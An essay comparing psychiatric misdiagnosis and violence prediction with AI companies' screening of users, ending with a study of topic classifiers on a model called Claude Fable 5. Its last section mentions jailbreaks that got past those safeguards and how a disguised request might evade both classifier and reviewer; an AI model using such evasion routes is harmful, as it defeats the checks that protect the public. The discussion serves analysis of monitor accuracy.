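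John Cooper and colleagues interviewed newly admitted patients at public mental hospitals in New York and London, using the same questions and the same definition of schizophrenia in both cities. They then compared their diagnoses with the hospitals'. In the main comparison, published in 1972, hospital doctors had diagnosed schizophrenia in about 60% of the New York patients and about a third of the London patients. The researchers diagnosed it in roughly 30% of the New York group and 35% of the London group. Many of the New Yorkers whom the hospitals had diagnosed with schizophrenia had depression or mania by the researchers' definition.

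The researchers also showed films of patient interviews to several hundred psychiatrists in each country. The American and British psychiatrists mostly agreed about patients with textbook symptoms but disagreed sharply about some of the others. For example, 69% of the Americans and 2% of the British diagnosed a man from Brooklyn with schizophrenia. Both groups had watched the same interview, so the difference must have come from the psychiatrists.

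The project's definition was closer to British practice, so its agreement with the London hospitals does not prove that they were right. Bemporad and Pinsker (1974), in *Schizophrenia*, noted that psychiatrists had argued since 1896 about whether schizophrenia was one disease, several, or a severe reaction to stress. The American definition was broad, like the Soviet one, and left much to the judgment of whoever made the diagnosis.

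That judgment appears to have varied with race. In 1973 the project's researchers compared Black and white patients in their New York sample. The hospitals had diagnosed schizophrenia more often in the Black patients and depression more often in the white patients, but the project's own diagnoses showed no such difference.

### The gap between Black and white patients

In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association adopted a much narrower definition of schizophrenia, with explicit criteria for doctors to check. If loose definitions had caused the racial gap in diagnosis, the gap should have closed after that.

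The racial gap in schizophrenia diagnoses persisted after the diagnostic manual was revised in 1980. Charles Olbert and colleagues combined the results of American studies that used the 1980 manual or a later edition. As *The weaponization of medicine* reports, they found that Black people were about 2.4 times as likely as white people to be diagnosed with schizophrenia. The gap was not smaller to a statistically significant degree in the fourteen studies that used structured interviews or symptom checklists, although the analysis could have missed a small effect.

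Black patients are also overrepresented in records from ordinary medical offices. *Examining racial disparity in psychotic disorders related ambulatory care visits* analyzed 1,155 visits by people with schizophrenia and related diagnoses between 2010 and 2015. Black people make up about 13% of the US population but accounted for 24% of the schizophrenia visits and 26% of those for unspecified psychosis. Because these figures count visits, patients who see a doctor frequently have more influence on them. The figures also cannot show how many of the diagnoses were correct.

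One explanation is that clinicians judge Black patients differently. In 1988 the sociologists Marti Loring and Brian Powell tested this by sending psychiatrists two case descriptions and varying the patient's race and sex, or leaving them out. The 290 who replied tended to see more violence and suspicion in the Black patients, and were more likely to diagnose Black men with paranoid schizophrenia. The symptoms were identical, so they cannot explain the different diagnoses, though the study is old and used written cases rather than real consultations. Researchers now test language models in a similar way, by changing a user's apparent identity and keeping the request the same.

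Another explanation is that clinicians notice psychotic symptoms in Black patients and overlook the mood disorder behind them. Severe depression and bipolar disorder, in which periods of depression alternate with periods of mania, can both cause hallucinations and delusions. A clinician who learns that a patient hears voices but does not ask enough about mood may diagnose schizophrenia. *Racial differences in the major clinical symptom domains of bipolar disorder* raises this possibility for bipolar disorder. Surveys find that disorder at similar rates across racial groups, though with too few cases to rule out a difference. A patient misdiagnosed in this way may spend years on antipsychotic drugs without getting a mood stabilizer such as lithium.

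Michael Gara and colleagues tested this account in 2012 with about 600 patients at six American sites. They recorded structured interviews, removed clues to race from the transcripts and asked experts to diagnose the patients from these. They then compared the experts' diagnoses with those made in the clinic. Even after the researchers adjusted for whether the experts saw a serious mood disorder, Black patients were more likely than white patients to have received a schizophrenia-type diagnosis in the clinic. So at least part of the gap comes from how clinicians weigh symptoms when they know the patient's race.

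The remaining explanation is that Black Americans actually develop schizophrenia more often, because more of them are exposed to its causes. Researchers have linked the illness to poverty, city life, trauma and migration. Black Caribbean migrants in Britain and Surinamese migrants in the Netherlands also have high rates. The risk for people with dark skin appears to be higher in neighborhoods with more white residents, which suggests that isolation or discrimination contributes.

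The best American evidence for this view comes from a study of people born into a California health plan between 1959 and 1967. Michaeline Bresnahan and colleagues reported in 2007 that Black members were about three times as likely as white members to develop schizophrenia, or about twice as likely after adjusting for their families' economic position at birth. The researchers confirmed diagnoses with their own interviews where they could, so careless diagnosis by clinicians is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But they found possible cases through treatment records, so clinicians had already influenced who was considered.

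Each explanation has evidence behind it, but none of the studies can show exactly how much of the gap each one accounts for. Structured interviews do not settle the question either. They can standardize the wording of a question about whether people are following you, but the interviewer still has to decide whether a Black man's account of police following him is a delusion. Olbert's result could therefore reflect either a bias shared by interviewers, which standard questions would reproduce, or a real difference in illness, which they should detect.

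A real difference in rates would not excuse the misdiagnoses. Even if schizophrenia were twice as common in one group, a psychiatrist who expected to find it there would still misdiagnose some patients who have depression, and they would get the wrong treatment. An AI company that flagged one group of users more often would likewise need to show that its flags were correct as often in that group as in others, even if that group had a higher base rate of dangerous intent. To show this, it would need a way to check users' intentions independently of the classifier.

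### How homosexuality entered and left the manual

Psychiatrists have diagnosed schizophrenia too widely, but it is a real illness, whereas American psychiatry listed homosexuality as a disorder when it was not one. *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) traces how this happened. In the 19th century, doctors began to treat as illness what churches had treated as sin. Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, thought that homosexuality could not be classified as an illness. After his death in 1939, most psychoanalysts decided that it was an illness they could cure, although nobody ever verified their cures. Their views dominated American psychiatry in 1952, when the American Psychiatric Association published its first manual, which classified homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance". The 1968 edition moved it to a list of sexual deviations.

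The psychoanalysts had drawn their conclusions from patients who came to them unhappy, and some other theories relied on studies of prisoners. A psychiatrist who met gay men only in these settings would naturally conclude that gay men in general were troubled. Someone who studied only the conversations that an AI company's filters had flagged would make the same mistake about its users.

Alfred Kinsey, a sex researcher, surveyed thousands of people who were not psychiatric patients and reported in 1948 and 1953 that homosexuality was far more common than psychiatrists believed. His figure of 10% was too high, and Drescher puts the modern estimate at 1% to 4%. But even the modern estimate contradicts the claim that homosexuality was extremely rare.

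The psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a more direct test in 1957. She recruited 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients, and matched them in pairs by age, intelligence and education. She gave them standard psychological tests of the time, including the Rorschach inkblots, then passed the results to expert judges without saying which men were gay. The judges rated the two groups as equally well adjusted and could not reliably pick out the gay man in each pair.

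Hooker had looked for gay men who were not in treatment, so her sample could not show how common mental illness was among gay men in general. But psychiatrists claimed that all gay men were severely disturbed, and a group of well-adjusted gay men was enough to refute that. Most psychiatrists ignored the finding for more than a decade.

Gay and lesbian activists disrupted the American Psychiatric Association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. In 1970, according to *The weight of harm*, they interrupted a speaker who was discussing aversive conditioning, which tries to change behavior by pairing it with something unpleasant. The association then gave them a place on the program. At a 1971 panel called "Gay is Good", the activists Frank Kameny and Barbara Gittings explained how the diagnosis of homosexuality affected people who received it. They returned in 1972 with John Fryer, a gay psychiatrist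 who hid his identity and appeared as "Dr. H. Anonymous" because he could have lost his career by speaking openly.

The association's committee on diagnoses now had to decide what a mental disorder was. Robert Spitzer, who chaired the subcommittee on homosexuality, compared the conditions in the manual. He concluded that nearly all of them regularly caused distress or impaired a person's ability to function socially. Homosexuality in itself did neither, so the committee agreed that it was not a disorder. Other committees reviewed the proposal, and on December 15, 1973, the association's board voted to remove the diagnosis.

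Psychoanalysts who disagreed petitioned for a vote of the whole membership. About 10,000 psychiatrists voted, and 58% supported the board. Opponents later complained that science cannot be decided by a vote. Drescher replies that the opponents had demanded the vote themselves, and that the ballot asked members whether they favored the board's decision, which followed a scientific review.

The correction was incomplete, because the association replaced homosexuality with "sexual orientation disturbance", a diagnosis for people who were distressed by their attraction to their own sex and wanted to change it. The 1980 manual replaced this with "ego-dystonic homosexuality", which covered much the same people. Both diagnoses kept a weakness of Spitzer's test, which counted distress regardless of its cause. A man might well be distressed because employers and relatives despised him for being gay,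 and the manual classified his reaction as a disorder. Critics asked whether short people who disliked their height were mentally ill too. The diagnoses also gave therapists a justification for continuing to offer conversion therapy. The association dropped the last of these diagnoses in 1987, and the World Health Organization removed homosexuality from its own classification in 1990.

### Why the correction took so long

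The association took 21 years to remove homosexuality from its manual and 35 to remove the last diagnosis that replaced it. Sixteen years passed between Hooker's study and the board's vote. Gainty attributes the change to activism and slow social change, not new scientific information. She is right in the narrow sense that the main studies were old by 1973. Zachar and Kendler (2012) give a fuller account in *The removal of Pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality*. They argue that no single discovery caused the change, but that the protests started a real scientific debate in journals and committees as well as at conferences. The evidence alone had not persuaded psychiatrists, but without it the committee would have had little basis for distinguishing homosexuality from other conditions that people might want removed.

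The activists also had advantages that most psychiatric patients lack. Kameny and Gittings were not in anyone's custody, and could organize, travel to meetings and embarrass psychiatrists in front of their colleagues. The men at Ionia could only write to the doctors holding them. The activists were objecting to a single published entry in a manual, and one association had the power to delete it. Some psychiatrists in the association also wanted the change, including younger leaders who thought their profession should pay more attention to social problems.

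Racial disparities in schizophrenia diagnosis are much harder to correct this way. The manual contains no racial criterion to delete, and many people with the diagnosis need treatment for it. The errors occur in separate consultations, where patients see only their own diagnosis and a clinician may sincerely believe that each one is right. The pattern appears only when researchers compare thousands of cases by race. They have done this since at least the 1970s, but the gap remains.

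## Predicting which patients will be violent

Unlike a diagnosis of schizophrenia, a prediction of violence has an obvious test, which is to release the patient and see whether they become violent. Hospitals rarely do this with patients they consider dangerous, but in 1966 a court ruling forced New York State to carry out something close to this test on nearly a thousand patients at once.

### The Baxstrom patients

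A New York court convicted Johnnie Baxstrom of assault in April 1959 and sentenced him to two and a half to three years in prison. In 1961 a prison doctor certified him insane, and the state moved him to Dannemora, a hospital that the prison department ran for mentally ill prisoners. When his sentence ended that December, officials kept him there. They had already decided, without hearing from him, that he was unsuitable for an ordinary mental hospital.

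In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that New York had denied Baxstrom equal treatment. Other people facing commitment could ask a jury to review whether they were mentally ill, and the state could send them to a prison-department hospital only after a court had found them dangerous. The justices did not decide whether Baxstrom was dangerous, but they noted that every psychiatrist who testified, including the assistant director of Dannemora, the prison-department hospital holding him, had seen no reason to keep him out of a civil hospital.

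New York then transferred 967 patients from its two hospitals for the criminally insane to civil hospitals. The psychologist John Monahan recounts in *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior* that the civil hospitals prepared by setting up secure wards and teaching their staff judo. They needed very little of this. Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed the patients for four years and found that only 20% assaulted anyone, in the hospital or outside. Just 3% behaved dangerously enough for the state to send them back to a hospital for the criminally insane.

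Many of the patients never had much chance to be violent in public. *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (Steadman and Keveles, 1972) found that after four years about half were still in civil hospitals, 27% were living in the community and 14% had died. A separate follow-up of 121 patients who had left hospital is more informative about life outside. Over an average of two and a half years, courts convicted nine of a crime, and only one of those crimes was violent. But the hospitals had presumably released the patients who worried them least, and convictions miss much violence.

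The follow-up also tests the label better than it tests psychiatrists' skill, because nobody had examined all 967 patients just before the transfer and predicted what each would do. In Baxstrom's own case, administrators had overruled the doctors. But the follow-up does establish that several hundred people whom New York had kept in its most secure hospitals could live in ordinary ones without assaulting anybody.

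Steadman and Cocozza then looked for traits that would have identified the violent minority. They scored each patient on juvenile record, number of previous arrests, convictions for violent crime and the severity of the original offense. Of 20 patients arrested for a violent crime after release, 17 were under 50 and had high scores. Yet for every patient of that age and score who was dangerous, at least two were not, and they concluded that the best strategy was still to predict that nobody would be violent. That strategy minimizes the number of wrong predictions, but it is best only if a needless detention is as bad as a missed assault. Few hospital directors would weigh the two equally, since the public blames them for the assaults.

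### Monahan's "one out of three"

Monahan collected eight studies that checked predictions of violence. One covers a second court-ordered release, in Pennsylvania in 1971, after which 14% of 438 former patients injured someone within four years. The studies report "false positives" as the share of people predicted to be violent who were not. Statisticians more often use "false-positive rate" for the share of harmless people whom a test flags, which is usually far smaller.

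Harry Kozol and colleagues conducted the most careful study, spending ten years on almost 600 offenders. At least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker examined each person independently, and the team added psychological tests and a full life history. Of the 49 people they judged dangerous and could follow in the community, about 35% committed a serious assault within five years, compared with 8% of those they judged safe. The team could clearly predict violence to some extent, since the first group was four times as likely to attack someone, but they were wrong about two of every three people they called dangerous.

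Other predictions were less accurate. In New York, psychiatrists assessed defendants whom the courts had found unfit for trial. Police later rearrested 14% of the "dangerous" group and 16% of the others for violent offenses. In California, officials sorted more than 7,000 parolees by their case histories and psychiatric reports. Over the next year, the violent crime rate was 3.1 per 1,000 among the "potentially aggressive" and 2.8 per 1,000 among the rest. For each parolee the officials correctly labeled "potentially aggressive", they mislabeled 326.

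Official records miss some violence, so some of the predictions counted as errors were correct. The records would have to miss a great deal of violence for the California scheme to be reasonably accurate, though the omissions might matter for Kozol's.

In a longer review for clinicians, *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* (1981), Monahan concluded that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in at most one of three predictions of violence over several years. This was the best result available, and it applied to people in institutions who had a mental illness and had already been violent. Violence is more common in that group than in the general public, so predictions of violence are more likely to be right.

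The review also warns clinicians against assuming that more information about a patient will make their predictions more accurate. In one experiment, psychologists predicted students' grades from either four facts or the same four plus 18 others. The extra facts made them less accurate but more confident. Monahan still expected clinicians to improve if they began with the base rate and moved away from it only for good evidence.

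### *Barefoot v. Estelle*

Two years later these findings reached the Supreme Court in a death penalty case. Before sentencing a convicted murderer to death, a Texas jury had to decide whether he was likely to be violent again. At Thomas Barefoot's sentencing, the state called two psychiatrists, Dr. Holbrook and Dr. Grigson, neither of whom had examined him. The prosecutor described a hypothetical man with Barefoot's history and asked what such a man would do. Grigson answered that he was "100% sure" the man would commit more violence.

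In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the American Psychiatric Association filed a brief supporting Barefoot's argument that psychiatrists could not predict long-term dangerousness reliably enough to testify about it. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument by six votes to three. The majority did not dispute the research, and it quoted Monahan's one-in-three figure. It observed that neither Barefoot nor the association claimed psychiatrists were "always wrong with respect to future dangerousness, only most of the time".

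The Court's best argument was that the legal system would still have to predict behavior if psychiatrists could not testify. Judges do it when they set bail, and parole boards do it when they release prisoners. A Texas jury would still have to decide whether Barefoot was likely to commit more violence, but with less information. The majority added that ordinary rules of evidence let jurors hear doubtful testimony and decide what it is worth, because the other side can cross-examine the witness and call its own experts.

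Barefoot's trial shows that this protection may be weak. His lawyers called no expert to contradict the two psychiatrists, and Texas law allowed a defendant without money a total of $500 for investigators and expert witnesses. At a later hearing, after the jury had already chosen death, another psychiatrist said that a doctor who claimed to be 100% sure without examining the patient would lose his hospital post for arrogance.

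The majority in *Barefoot v. Estelle* treated reliability as a question for the jury, whatever the penalty. Blackmun dissented, arguing that testimony wrong two times out of three might be tolerable in a lawsuit over money but not where a life was at stake. *Their Futures, So Full of Dread* (Perlin, 2024) calls the ruling the most roundly criticized criminal procedure decision in modern history.

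### Modern risk instruments

Clinicians now often use a structured instrument, a fixed list of risk factors such as previous violence, instead of relying on an unaided impression. Researchers have developed more than 400 of these instruments. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 36 instruments, covering 10,460 people who had left secure psychiatric hospitals in 12 countries.

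Most of the studies measured how well an instrument ranks people, meaning how often a patient who later becomes violent has a higher score than one who does not. A coin toss would get this right half the time. When Ogonah and colleagues combined the better studies of four widely used instruments, they got results between 64% and 72%.

To decide what to do with a particular patient, a hospital needs more than a good ranking. It needs the positive predictive value and the negative predictive value, which is the share of people labeled safe who turn out to be safe. Only nine of the 50 studies reported such figures. For violent reoffending, positive predictive values ran from 30% to 74% and negative ones from 70% to 96%. The reviewers rated 49 of the 50 studies as having a high risk of bias, mostly because of how they analyzed their data, so there is little reason to trust the upper ends of those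 ranges.

An earlier meta-analysis by Seena Fazel, who was also senior author on the 2023 review, covered a broader set of instruments. According to *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations*, the meta-analysis found a median positive predictive value of about 41% and a negative predictive value above 90%. The 41% looks slightly better than Monahan's one in three, but the studies cover different people over different periods, so the difference is weak evidence of progress.

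The high negative predictive values mean less than they seem to, because most patients do not go on to be violent. *Does compulsory community treatment for discharged forensic hospital patients work?* reports that 10.9% of 2,248 patients discharged from Swedish secure hospitals committed a violent offense within two years. A doctor who predicted that none of them would, without examining anyone, would have had a negative predictive value of 89%.

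Even so, these instruments are useful for some decisions. A patient with a low score is a reasonable candidate for more freedom, and a high score can justify more frequent appointments. Ogonah and colleagues advise against using them to decide how long someone stays in hospital unless studies have shown that they identify most of those who become violent. *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation*, a study of offenders with psychosis, similarly warns against extending anyone's detention on a high-risk score alone. About four in ten of the offenders whom two instruments rated high-risk had no incident of violence or suicidal behavior.

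### How many people to detain

The number needed to detain is how many people a hospital must hold to stop one of them from being violent. Dividing one by the positive predictive value gives a rough estimate, which assumes that detention works perfectly.

| Group labeled dangerous | Share later violent | People detained for each violent one |
|---|---|---|
| Baxstrom patients | 20% | 5 |
| Patients released in Pennsylvania | 14% | 7 |
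| Kozol's offenders | 35% | 3 |
| Median instrument in Fazel's meta-analysis | 41% | 2 to 3 |

The true numbers are probably higher, because the Baxstrom figure includes assaults inside civil hospitals, not all of which a more secure hospital would have prevented. Detention also has to last as long as the risk does. Stopping one violent Baxstrom patient for the four years of the study would have taken a total of twenty years of confinement, sixteen of them served by people who were not going to assault anyone. But a violent person may attack more than once, so preventing one person's violence can spare several victims.

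### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

All these groups had high base rates, because a court or hospital had already identified their members as offenders or dangerous patients. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* reports an argument by the psychiatrist George Szmukler and others that violence among people with mental disorders in general is so rare that even a highly accurate instrument would make many mistakes. A short formula explains why, combining the base rate with the test's sensitivity (the share of dangerous people it catches) and its false-positive rate (the share of harmless people it flags).

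Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

The top line counts the correct flags, and the bottom line counts all the flags.

OxMIV is an online calculator that estimates the risk of violent crime in people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. It flags 62% of those who go on to commit a violent crime and 6% of those who don't, but its positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct, is only 11%. These figures imply that a little over 1% of the patients were violent. If it flagged the same 62% and 6% in a group where 12% were violent, which is roughly the two-year rate after discharge from a secure hospital, 58% of its flags would be correct, solely because violence is more common in that group.

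An AI company that screens all its users has the opposite problem, because almost none of them are dangerous. Suppose a company has one billion users, of whom one in a million is planning an attack. Its detector catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That is far better than any instrument in the psychiatric studies. Human reviewers then examine every flagged user, keeping 99% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones.

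| Stage | Planners | Innocent users | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 990 | about 1,000,000 | about 0.1% |
| Kept by the reviewers | about 980 | about 10,000 | about 9% |

Roughly one flag in a thousand is correct after the first stage, and about one in eleven after the second. The two stages together miss 20 planners. Spending ten minutes on each flag would take the reviewers about 167,000 hours.

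These results depend heavily on the assumed base rate, which no company knows. If one user in 100,000 were planning an attack, about half of the flags that remained after review would be correct. The example also assumes that each user is assessed only once. If a detector assessed every conversation separately, with the same 0.1% error rate and random errors, it would wrongly flag nearly one in ten innocent users after 100 conversations each.

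### When both stages make the same mistake

The human review improves the result so much because the example assumes that the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the detector's. Under that assumption, a third check as good as the second would raise the positive predictive value to about 91%, and a company could reach any accuracy it wanted by hiring more reviewers.

In practice, the only innocent users the reviewers see are those the detector has already flagged by mistake. A novelist who has written a convincing bomb plot is flagged because the text looks like planning, and it will look like planning to a human too. If the reviewers upheld 10% of the false flags rather than 1%, about 100,000 innocent users would remain flagged and the positive predictive value would fall from 9% to about 1%. Reviewers who do well on a random sample of users could easily do this badly on the flagged ones.

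In Kozol's study, five professionals examined each offender separately, and most of their predictions of danger were still wrong. They had met the same person and read the same history, so they could all be misled by the same things. More checking can't reveal information that the evidence doesn't contain, and what someone will do in three years may depend on events that haven't happened yet.

Knowing that a user was flagged can also influence the reviewer. Monahan's 1981 review describes an experiment in which people judged offenders after seeing a statistical estimate of each offender's chance of succeeding on parole. A figure of 35% made them more pessimistic, but they ignored good news, treating 75% the same as 55%. A reviewer who sees a high danger score may likewise act on it and ignore reassuring evidence, especially if mistakenly clearing someone planning violence would be far more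 visible than keeping an innocent user on the list.

A company could make the stages more independent by hiding the detector's score from reviewers, mixing unflagged conversations into their queue, or giving them evidence that wasn't available to the detector. Only the last helps with the novelist, who can show a publishing contract, but it requires the company to find out more about people who are nearly all innocent.

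The software and the person checking it can also miss the same people. A planner who describes the work as a safety audit may get past both, although the example already assumes that the detector catches 99% of planners.

### When a low predictive value is good enough

A defender of screening can accept this arithmetic and still argue that a 0.1% positive predictive value is fine if a flag does very little harm and an attack would kill a great many people. This is right for the mildest responses. Suppose the company responds to each flag by sending the user to a less capable model, which wastes ten minutes of an innocent person's time. The detector flags about 1,010 innocent people for each planner, so together they lose about a week per planner. Even if only one planner in a hundred would otherwise have succeeded, innocent users lose about two years in total for each attack prevented. Preventing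 an attack that would have killed even a handful of people is worth that much lost time.

The reply is weaker even when the only consequence is a refusal, because refusals harm some users more than others. Most users lose a few minutes, but Hugging Face staff lost tools they needed while they were investigating a break-in. Security researchers and novelists may also be flagged repeatedly, because they keep doing the work that triggered the first flag.

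The argument for screening does not justify bans, at least when nobody has reviewed the flags. A million innocent people would lose their accounts, and some would lose their work too. The company would gain very little, because it could already have refused the dangerous request, and someone planning an attack can often get around a ban by opening another account or downloading an open-weight model. A ban's added benefit is only the harm it prevents that a refusal would not, so weighing the entire attack against the harm to innocent users overstates that benefit.

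Referring users to the police, as OpenAI already does in some cases, could add a very large benefit, because the police can stop someone whom a company can only inconvenience. But referrals based on the detector alone would give the police a million names, too many to be useful. Even after the reviewers' work, and with every favorable assumption in the example, about ten innocent people would be referred for each person planning violence. Those flags would be right less than half as often as the label that New York put on the Baxstrom patients.

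A one-in-eleven chance of a planned massacre might justify a discreet check of public records but not an armed search of eleven homes, and the company cannot control which response the police choose. A referral therefore needs evidence, such as a named target or a purchase of materials, beyond a suspicious conversation and a second reading of it. The base rate is much higher among users with such evidence against them, so the same formula gives a much higher probability that the suspicion is correct.

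The argument that preventing a large enough disaster justifies harming innocent people has no limit, since it would also justify locking up a thousand people to stop one who was dangerous enough. Somebody has to decide what may be done to innocent people at a given probability of violence. Monahan wanted clinicians to state that probability, such as a 50% chance of an assault within two weeks, and leave legislators and judges to decide whether it was high enough. When he wrote in 1981, no American state had specified how likely violence had to be before a court could commit someone as dangerous.

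## Screening by topic on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that detect certain topics and give little weight to who is asking or why. When they detect one of these topics, a less capable model usually answers instead. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist who ask the same question about a virus get the same treatment, so Anthropic doesn't have to guess which is which.

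In its launch announcement, Anthropic named three topics for screening: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model by training another one on its outputs). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a safety document of more than 300 pages, added a fourth, the development of the most advanced, or "frontier", language models, including work such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for them.

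### What happens to a flagged request

Cybersecurity screening has two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic. If it flags something as suspicious, a separate language model decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's verdict into account. This second model is like a human reviewer who has already seen a detector's score, so the two stages probably share some mistakes.

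In one of Anthropic's tests, the model had to build working attacks on the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, so some of the work may get through before the flag. Anthropic made no effort to disguise the purpose of that test. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did try to evade the safeguards, and within a few hours they found a method that worked for single questions.

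Users see different results depending on how they reach the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at launch, answers the flagged request, and the app notifies the user of the switch. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal by default, with a code indicating the reason, and can choose to have Opus answer instead. In the programming tool Claude Code, the switch appeared in a separate log entry and not in the answer. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, people testing the model had to search these logs to find out which model had answered.

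### The written rules and the safety margin

For the cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic has published rules that sort requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply, offer far more to attackers than to defenders.
- High-risk dual-use work includes penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its systems, and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw.
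- Low-risk dual-use work includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other models can already find.
- Benign work includes debugging, secure coding and responding to break-ins.

Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to block everything in the first two groups. The company acknowledges that security professionals routinely do high-risk dual-use work, and that only the context, such as who is doing it and with whose permission, separates legitimate work from crime. The classifiers block all of this work because Anthropic did not yet have good enough ways to limit access to people it could trust.

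Anthropic intends to allow most of the other two groups, but it also sets the classifiers to block many requests that it believes are harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin lets fewer dangerous requests through. It also weakens jailbreaks, which are requests worded to defeat the safeguards, because a minor jailbreak may reach only the harmless material inside the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so many of the false positives were deliberate.

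The classifiers soon became even stricter. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 identify software flaws, and their report led to the government order that took the model offline for part of June. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and it considered finding them routine defensive work. Even so, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging, so programmers lost some access to the model.

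### How often the classifiers fire

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Independent testers reported higher rates, collected in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

| Who measured | What they counted | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | User sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its Intelligence Index, a set of 10 tests | About 8% |
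| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These figures are compatible because they come from different mixtures of requests. Suppose 3% of sessions concern biology or security, and the classifiers flag all of those and 1% of the rest. The classifiers would then flag about 4% of sessions overall, which fits Anthropic's figure, but biologists would trigger the safeguards every time and most other people almost never would.

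The figures also don't include a false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the classifiers flag. Calculating one requires deciding which requests were harmless. If that means the user had no bad intentions, nearly all sessions are harmless and nearly all fallbacks are mistakes, so the false-positive rate per session would be close to the fallback rate. But that rate would be an average across all users, and so a poor guide to how often the classifiers wrongly flag a biologist's requests.

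Anthropic defines a false positive differently, as a flag on content outside the classifier's written scope. By that definition, blocking a virologist's question about a vaccine is correct, however good her intentions. The 5% figure includes both flags like that one and flags on innocent homework, and nobody can work out the share of each from the total.

Exam questions are a simpler case, since the people who write benchmarks aren't planning attacks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, and 56% when each flagged question counted as wrong. The classifiers must have flagged at least 37% of the questions. Opus must have answered at least five out of six flagged questions correctly, so a student using Fable 5 would have lost very little.

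Professionals lose more from the fallback. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5, which is the same model with some safeguards lifted for vetted users, produced a working exploit in 88% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic blocks the work because of that gap, but the block also denies honest penetration testers the extra capability.

### The August revision

Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. By June it no longer trusted that approach, partly because its newest models were better than specialized software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It therefore launched Fable 5 with a classifier that sent almost all biology questions to Opus, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic says that refining the classifier first would have delayed the release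 by weeks or months.

On August 7, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

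In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version, instead described the 85% as the reduction for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. If that is accurate, the reduction across all biology questions must be smaller, unless hardly anyone asks Fable 5 research questions.

The same announcement says in one place that cybersecurity false positives fell by 60% and in another that interventions per session fell by about 60%, which are different measures. Part of the drop came from a change in the rules, because Anthropic now allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. A company can reduce interventions by loosening its rules without making its classifier any better at recognizing harmless requests.

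The best evidence for a false-positive rate is a test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. Anthropic took a sample of real cybersecurity sessions from older models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and measured how many of these the newer safeguards would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. This is the right kind of test because every session in it is supposed to be harmless, but a language model decided which sessions were harmless by applying Anthropic's own rules.

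### Who bears the cost

Topic screening avoids several problems that psychiatrists created with their labels. Anthropic doesn't have to conclude that a flagged user is dangerous, and the user doesn't have to show identification. Users gain little by lying about why they are asking, because the classifiers detect the topic. There is also less opportunity for bias against the person asking, although the classifiers could still treat the same question differently in another language or dialect. Flagged users get a somewhat weaker answer and a notice, which is mild enough for the company to justify even when almost all of them are innocent.

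Screening by topic burdens the same people every day. A virologist can't use the best public model for most of her work, and rewording her questions doesn't help, because she works on the screened topic.

Some of the most alarming requests in biology are also among the most useful. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic, which gives both examples, argues that sophisticated attackers exploit this overlap by presenting dangerous work as ordinary research, and that without screening by topic it would have had to withhold the model from everyone for longer.

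That argument is persuasive for virology, where one mistake could help someone cause an epidemic. It was always weaker for questions about lab results, and Anthropic stopped blocking most of those within two months. The August revision is also evidence that a topic category can shrink, whereas psychiatric categories shrank slowly if at all. Anthropic could narrow its category quickly because it wrote the rules, received the complaints and retrained the classifier itself.

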